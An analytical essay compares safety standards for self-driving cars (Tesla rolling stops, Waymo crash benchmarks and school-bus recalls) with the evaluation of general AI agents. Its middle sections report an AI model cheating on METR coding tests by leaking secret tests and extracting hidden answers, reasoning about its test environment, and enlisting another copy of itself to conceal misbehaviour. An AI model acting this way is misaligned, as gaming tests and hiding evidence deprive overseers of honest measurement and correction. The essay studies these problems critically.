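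Some rules cover this case directly. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line, if the road is clear, to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less. This cyclist is doing 12 mph, so a strictly lawful car stays behind her. Other rules are vaguer. Where the law bans crossing except to avoid "a hazard or obstruction", D'Amato and colleagues would let a car treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction, but it is unclear whether a moving cyclist would count. They accept that strict compliance may reduce mobility, and think a developer who considers a rule pointless should raise it with the regulator.

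MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018) describes a consultation by Britain's Law Commission on whether self-driving cars should sometimes break the rules by mounting the kerb, exceeding the speed limit or edging through a crowd of pedestrians. For speeding, the idea was to allow roughly the tolerance that British police generally apply, which is 10 percent plus 2 mph, so a car could do 35 in a 30 mph zone. Gerdes rejects this kind of "naturalistic" driving because the fact that everyone speeds is not a legal defence.

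In October 2020 Tesla gave some drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software a "rolling stop" feature, which followed custom rather than law by letting the car pass through an all-way stop without halting. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car could do this only if the driver had enabled the feature, the junction was an all-way stop, and every road into it had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to be travelling below 5.6 mph, have sufficient visibility, and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The Drive reports that the feature came with the "Average" and "Assertive" driving profiles, so the owner chose it along with a style of driving.

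After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and disable the rolling-stop feature. Tesla knew of no crashes, but this is weak evidence of safety unless we know how many rolling stops the cars had made. Insurance Journal (2022) quotes Elon Musk's reply that "there were no safety issues", because the car merely slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear.

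Musk's case is stronger than it may sound, because even at 5.6 mph a car can usually stop for anyone it sees. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², it stops within about 1.7 metres. The danger is to people it fails to see, and the car checks the conditions about pedestrians and visibility with the same sensors and software that would have missed them. A full stop gives the car another chance to see them and gives them time to get clear.

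A principle from computer science is also relevant to the dispute. Knox and colleagues quote standard textbooks that advise designers to specify the outcome they want, not the way to achieve it. By that standard, a rule requiring a full stop resembles reward shaping, since nobody values the stop for its own sake. But lawmakers have a reason to regulate the method, because a police officer can see whether a driver stopped but not how much risk he took. That reason is weaker for software, since a regulator could read Tesla's seven conditions and check the logs. Tesla could have used this to argue for a change in the law. It had no good reason to let owners choose whether their cars made full stops, because the extra risk fell partly on pedestrians, who had no say in that choice.

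The problem continued after Tesla turned off the feature. In February 2023 the company recalled 362,758 cars, partly because their software might still fail to stop completely and didn't always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). Rolling stops could also return without anyone writing a rule for them, a risk that Etzioni and Etzioni see in any car that learns by watching people.

D'Amato and colleagues stress another advantage of obeying written rules. If self-driving cars reliably follow the traffic code, legislatures can change how they drive by changing the code. Human drivers follow a new speed limit only as far as they choose to. An AI agent that reliably followed public rules would give legislators the same control, but most of its tasks have no written rules as detailed as a traffic code.

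### When testers cannot agree on a score

Programming ought to be one of the clearer tasks for a general system, since a tester can run the finished code. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could program. It used the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

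The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts as cheating any attempt to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what to do with these attempts:

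| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

A small example shows why the range is so wide. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the tester throws out the four cheating attempts. So the same ten attempts could put tasks of that length beyond the model's horizon, within it or right at its edge.

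All three treatments have something wrong with them. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as a failure may understate its ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

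Hardly anyone would call stealing the answer a good way to fix software, so this is not a deep disagreement about values. The score was in doubt because METR could no longer tell from it whether the model had the skill it wanted to measure. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so some cheating may occur where the instructions didn't rule out a method. Similarly, the phrase "hazard or obstruction" leaves a car's developer to decide what counts.

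Driving software can game its objective too, especially in a simulator. On a real street, though, the car can get credit for a safe trip only by driving safely. It can't rewrite the accident report or move a cyclist it has hit. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, worked on computers that held material used to score it, and in at least two tasks it found a way to access that material. If this can happen with code, which testers can run, scoring an agent will be even harder on tasks where success depends on someone's opinion of its report.

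### Systems that can model their evaluators

A car's planner predicts what pedestrians and other drivers will do, but it has no model of the engineer who will read its logs, so it can't adjust its behaviour to impress her. Volkswagen's diesel cars did recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, but only because people at the company deliberately wrote software to do this. A language model trained on human writing has information about tests and testers, and may use it without anyone intending it to.

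METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These findings make passing a test weaker evidence that a model will behave well in use, though they don't prove that this model had a settled aim of deceiving anyone.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has some dangerous tendency. If a test catches the tendency nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm, a pass lowers that chance to about 1 percent. But if the model often recognises the test and behaves safely during it, so that the test catches the tendency only two times in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8 percent. The developer would see the same result in both cases, and might not know how reliable her test was.

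METR therefore found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggests OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning would make little sense for cars, because when a carmaker's logs show fewer collisions on the same roads, there have almost certainly been fewer collisions. Fewer recorded deceptions by a language model could mean that training has made it more honest or better at hiding its deception. METR says ordinary testing before release cannot distinguish the two, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

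## Comparison with human drivers as a safety standard

A collision count can serve as a safety standard only when it is compared with another count. For self-driving cars, the comparison is usually with a human benchmark, a measured rate of human performance. The calculation needs only four numbers, the crashes and miles driven for both the fleet and human drivers, but it is easy to choose the wrong ones.

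### Building the benchmark

Waymo explains its method on its Safety Impact hub web page. It takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Human crashes come from police records, and human mileage from state estimates for the same counties. The comparison includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars use, and it leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them.

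The unit of a crash rate matters as much as the source of the data. In 2022, police across the United States recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts how often its own vehicles crash, so it should compare its rate with the second figure. Compared with the first, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look 1.8 times as dangerous.

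The benchmark also has to reflect where the fleet drives. If people crash at a rate bᵢ in area i and the fleet drives mᵢ miles there, the matching human rate is

B = (m₁b₁ + … + mₙbₙ) / (m₁ + … + mₙ)

Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 4.8, which assumes the same mix of driving. A fleet with a rate of 3.5 is therefore safer than the drivers around it, even though its rate is above the citywide average. Real differences between places are just as large: Waymo's human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for time of day, because the states publish mileage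 only as an annual average.

NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the reported human rate by 0.68, which raises the injury benchmark by 47 percent. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 percent to 74 percent. Waymo does not apply this correction to its benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

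### The average driver and the attentive one

The hub compares Waymo's cars with everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. This is the right comparison for finding out whether the cars reduce crashes. It is less useful for finding out whether a car drives as well as a person ought to, which is closer to British law's standard of a careful and competent driver.

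Suppose drunk drivers cover 2 percent of the miles and have 20 percent of the injury crashes. Sober drivers then crash at 82 percent of the average rate (0.80 / 0.98). A car that crashes 10 percent less often than average would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a sober one, so its rating would depend on the benchmark. The choice hardly matters for a car that crashes 82 percent less often than average, because it would be safer than either. Waymo says the sober rate would be difficult to calculate for its cities, because that requires an estimate of how many miles drunk people drive.

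Drivers of newer cars are easier to separate from other drivers. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's own insurance claims over 25 million miles with those of people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than older cars. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than these drivers and 92 percent fewer than human drivers overall.

Waymo compares how its cars perform in individual crashes with a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that the model driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

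If the model is right, the car reacted much better than an attentive person would have. But the comparison seems to assume that both drivers approached at the same speed. A car that approached at just under 16 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before reaching her, because braking over a given distance removes a fixed amount from the square of a car's speed (here 17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9). NHTSA (2026) notes that this happened during school drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

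In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), the computer scientist Kuipers says that learner drivers are taught to slow down where an obstacle might appear, so that they never have to choose the lesser of two evils. A benchmark that starts when the child appears leaves out that judgement. NHTSA's investigation covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, including their speed.

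### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The hub gives these results, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
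| An airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

Waymo shows its own intervals only as bars on charts. Those in the table follow from the counts, on the assumption that the human rates are exact. (The counts in the first three rows also follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.)

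These are the company's own calculations, though anyone can download the data and repeat them. The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists is a 2025 paper by its own researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, there were 92 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than with human drivers, 82 percent fewer involving cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96 percent fewer at intersections. The results have hardly changed while the mileage has grown almost fivefold, which is some reassurance that the early ones weren't luck.

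Outside critics have focused on the data's limits. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and that the most severe crashes are too rare to support firm conclusions (Quartz, 2026). In June 2025, Waymo decided to focus its hub on the most severe outcomes, though figures for minor collisions can still be downloaded (Waymo release notes, 2025).

Empty seats probably explain little of the difference in injury crashes. A Waymo often drives with nobody inside to hurt, but Waymo replies that its injury figures also count people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Airbag crashes fell by 82 percent, the same as injury crashes.

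### How many miles show that a fleet is safe

A fleet needs far more miles to show that it rarely kills people. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Vance puts the American rate at around one death per 100 million miles. With the slightly more precise figure of 1.09, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a probability of e^(−λm) of covering m miles without a death, where λ is the death rate per mile. When that probability falls to 5 percent, a clean record shows with 95 percent confidence that the fleet is no worse than people:

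m = −ln 0.05 / λ = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo was 3.5 million miles short of 275 million at the end of June. It had earlier reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so it presumably passed that total in early July.

Waymo's mileage is too low to settle whether its cars are less deadly than human drivers. The requirement of 275 million miles applies only to a fleet with no deaths. One death raises it to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its serious-injury category and says it has not yet driven far enough to test them separately. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also covers every kind of American road. If that rate is half as high on the streets Waymo uses, the requirement doubles to 550 million miles. Meeting the requirement would show only that the cars are no worse than people. To show that they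 cause 80 percent fewer deaths, roughly their record on injuries, a fleet would need to drive about 1.4 billion miles without a death.

Software updates are another problem, because the hub pools miles driven by many versions. Waymo widely deployed one release in mid-September 2025 and replaced it within about two months. The fleet was driving two million miles a week at the time, so that version covered less than 20 million miles. Even with a fleet many times larger, it would be hard to prove the safety of each version from deaths alone.

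Waymo also uses simulation to look for evidence sooner. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations provide useful evidence about mistakes that people make, but they can't reveal mistakes that only the software makes, because the researchers began with human crashes.

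### School buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street, halted briefly, turned across the front of the bus and drove down its left side while children were getting off on the right. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports of the incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn't stop for school bus* (2025) reports that the agency thought there had probably been other incidents, given how many miles the fleet was driving.

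NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. This caused no known trouble until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. Making way for a bus is usually considerate, but here it overrode the rule to stop for school buses, which protects children.

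Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December because they could illegally pass school buses. It had installed new software between 5 and 17 November, and it knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers do the same, so the company evidently did not think a favourable comparison with people would excuse the defect.

The violations continued. In a letter in NHTSA's file, Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that the update was in place, and in one of them a student was still in the road. Some of these cars may not have had the new software yet, but that cannot explain what happened in January.

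On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The software had correctly stopped this time, but the worker mistakenly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

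In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents occurred after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

Waymo also says it is safer around school buses than people are. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer says that human drivers in Austin used to pass school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. Over a school year of 36 weeks, that is about 280 violations a week. Waymo's cars, at 1.5 a week, had the lower rate only if they did more than about 0.5 percent of the driving around the district's buses. The break-even share is now higher because the human total has fallen.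 Nobody has published Waymo's actual share, so the large number of human violations doesn't establish the claim, though it may be true.

### What an average hides

None of these incidents appears in the crash table, because nobody was hit. A driver who passes a hundred stopped school buses without hitting a child has a clean crash record but has still put many children in danger. Crash statistics will reflect that danger only after some children have been hurt.

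An average can also hide who bears the remaining risk. Waymo's table shows no sign that the cars have shifted danger onto pedestrians or cyclists as a whole, since injuries were much lower in both groups. Smaller groups are harder to assess. Suppose wheelchair users account for 1 percent of the 93 pedestrian injuries expected from human drivers, or about one injury. If three of the seven pedestrians injured by Waymo's cars had used wheelchairs, the risk to wheelchair users would have roughly tripled, while the reduction for pedestrians overall would still be 93 percent. With so few cases, though, that increase could be due to chance.

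Machines may endanger such groups in ways people would not expect. Koopman and colleagues describe a common computer vision system that failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests for long stretches of video, although a human viewer could see them plainly. Human drivers rarely make this mistake, so a test based on typical human errors would probably not cover it.

Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than expected from human drivers, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes therefore make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, the table does not separate crashes in which another driver was inattentive from those in which a Waymo braked unexpectedly.

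Cars in a fleet also make the same mistakes, because they run the same software. If 3,000 human drivers each have a 1 in 3,000 chance of making a certain mistake on any given day, they will average one such mistake a day between them, and almost never make ten. If a fleet of 3,000 cars has a 1 in 3,000 chance each day that every car makes the mistake, the long-run average is the same, but all 3,000 mistakes happen on one day, about once in eight years. Hospitals can cope much more easily with the injuries from one mistake a day than with those from 3,000 in a single day.

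Shared errors also weaken the statistics. The intervals in the table and the 275-million-mile formula both assume that crashes are independent. If a flaw appears only in deep snow, 275 million miles in cities without snow provide no evidence about it. Waymo has had several fleet-wide problems of this kind. A recall that NHTSA published in 2026 covered 3,791 vehicles whose software might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. The recall for closed freeway lanes followed a month later.

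A shared fix spreads just as quickly. Waymo took 12 days to update every car after the school-bus defect. According to NHTSA (2026), it began returning to freeways nine days after it started installing its construction-zone update. No campaign could retrain 3,000 human drivers in that time. But a fix that doesn't work fails in every car at once, and NHTSA is now investigating whether the school-bus update worked.

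### Human baselines for general systems

Human baselines for general AI systems exist mainly for tasks with a clear endpoint. METR's time horizon measure requires an estimate of how long a skilled person would take to complete each task. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Timing three people on each of the other 26 would take at least 624 hours of skilled work.

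Even a complete set of times would not be equivalent to a crash rate. The length of task that a model completes half the time measures ability, but a 50% success rate would be far too low for a taxi carrying passengers. Vance argues that machine-learning benchmarks generally have this weakness because they usually measure average performance, whereas driving requires good worst-case performance. Using figures of one death per 100 million miles and 100 decisions per mile, she calculates that a human driver makes about one fatal decision in 10 billion. She contrasts this with a text-generation system from Redwood Research that failed about 3 times in 100,000.

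Vance wrote before driverless fleets had reached their present size, and her comparison makes human drivers look better than they are because it counts only deaths, and nearly all bad decisions on the road kill nobody. Her distinction still applies to an agent that manages email. The agent might outperform a human assistant on an average day but send a confidential file to a competitor once in 50,000 messages. A test of 500 messages would very probably miss this failure.

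Honesty and staying within instructions have no equivalent of the human accident rate. To calculate one for honesty, someone would have to count the lies people tell at work and divide by the number of occasions on which they could have lied. Police records miss about a third of injury crashes, but researchers can estimate the gap from insurance data and telephone surveys. When a share u of cases goes unreported, the true number is the reported number divided by 1 − u. If u is 32 percent, that means multiplying by 1.47. If somewhere between 95 and 99 percent of lies go undetected, it means multiplying by anything from 20 to 100, a range too wide for the benchmark to be useful.

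Even an accurate human rate might be the wrong standard. Many people would not want a chatbot that deceives them as often as the average salesperson does, for reasons similar to those for a car fleet. A model with a dishonest salesperson's tendency to mislead may affect everyone who asks a certain kind of question, rather than one customer at a time. A professional standard seems more promising for tasks such as reviewing contracts, because a lawyer's duties to a client are already fairly well defined. For a new kind of task, there may be no existing professional standard to use.

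Comparing an AI system with people also requires someone who can judge the results. Anyone can recognise a crash, but a reviewer may lack the skill to find a subtle flaw in a long program. Suppose human programmers leave serious flaws in 10 programs out of 100, and reviewers find 9 of them. An AI system leaves serious flaws in 20 out of 100, but they are so unfamiliar that reviewers find only 6. The AI system would look safer than the programmers, even though it produced twice as many seriously flawed programs. This error could grow as AI systems improve, because their remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people can't see.

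### Acceptable misalignment

Van Lier and colleagues propose a safety standard that doesn't start from the crash rate of human drivers, and they compare it to building a playground. Some children will fall whatever the builder does, so the builder keeps the climbing frames low and the ground soft. These measures alone don't make the playground acceptable, since parents will also want to know how often children fall, which children are hurt worst, and whether the builder left out a reasonable precaution.

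Van Lier and colleagues argue that, in the same way, some risk of misalignment will remain in robots that keep learning, and that society should accept it only on three conditions. First, the risk must be limited, which depends on its likelihood and severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm can be undone. Second, someone must be able to justify the risk publicly, including who bears it and how those people can obtain protection or compensation. Third, the assessment must stay open to revision. They stress that public acceptance does not prove a risk ethically acceptable, because people may accept a technology when they lack information or alternatives.

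Waymo's school-bus problem is a good test because a human benchmark could have excused it. Waymo's cars meet that benchmark if they really do pass fewer buses illegally than people do. Under the new proposal, the absence of collisions would help Waymo show that the risk was limited, though a child in front of a moving car may suffer irreversible harm. Waymo's case that the risk was justified is weaker. Schoolchildren bore the risk and got little of the benefit, and the Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. According to CBS News, the district said the company had refused. A better average than human drivers is not enough to justify putting children at risk after their schools have objected.

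But the proposal doesn't say how much risk is too much. Van Lier and colleagues leave that to a group of experts and people affected, who would weigh the risk against the system's value to society. Such a group could hardly judge a self-driving car without asking how many people would be hurt if humans drove instead. A car could meet all three conditions on paper and still kill more people than the drivers it replaced. Van Lier and colleagues themselves return to the comparison with humans when they advise against redesigning a workplace around a robot that does the job worse than people do. Where a reliable rate of harm for humans exists, their conditions are best used in addition to it.

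For general systems, the proposal has more to offer, because its first condition can be applied without knowing how often a system fails. Nobody knows how often a shopping agent will buy the wrong thing, but if software outside the model caps its spending at $50 a month, that is the most a user can lose through those payments. Whoever sets the cap must also account for errors that affect many users at once. If a million people use the same agent, they could lose $50 million in one month, which is a serious risk for whoever has to compensate them, even though each user's loss is limited. Some harms can't be capped this way, such as the publication of somebody's medical records, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

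Van Lier and colleagues leave language-model systems to future work, and part of their plan would be difficult to apply to such systems. They want organisations such as hospitals and museums to use robots under several layers of supervision before anyone uses robots at home. Chatbots reached private users without this stage, so developers would have to apply the idea to new abilities, for example by first giving payment tools to a few supervised businesses.

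The third condition requires someone to notice when an assessment was wrong. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record the cars passing them, so the district could show that violations continued after Waymo had said the problem was fixed. To catch an AI agent that quietly exceeds its instructions, an office would need a similar record that neither the agent nor its developer can change.
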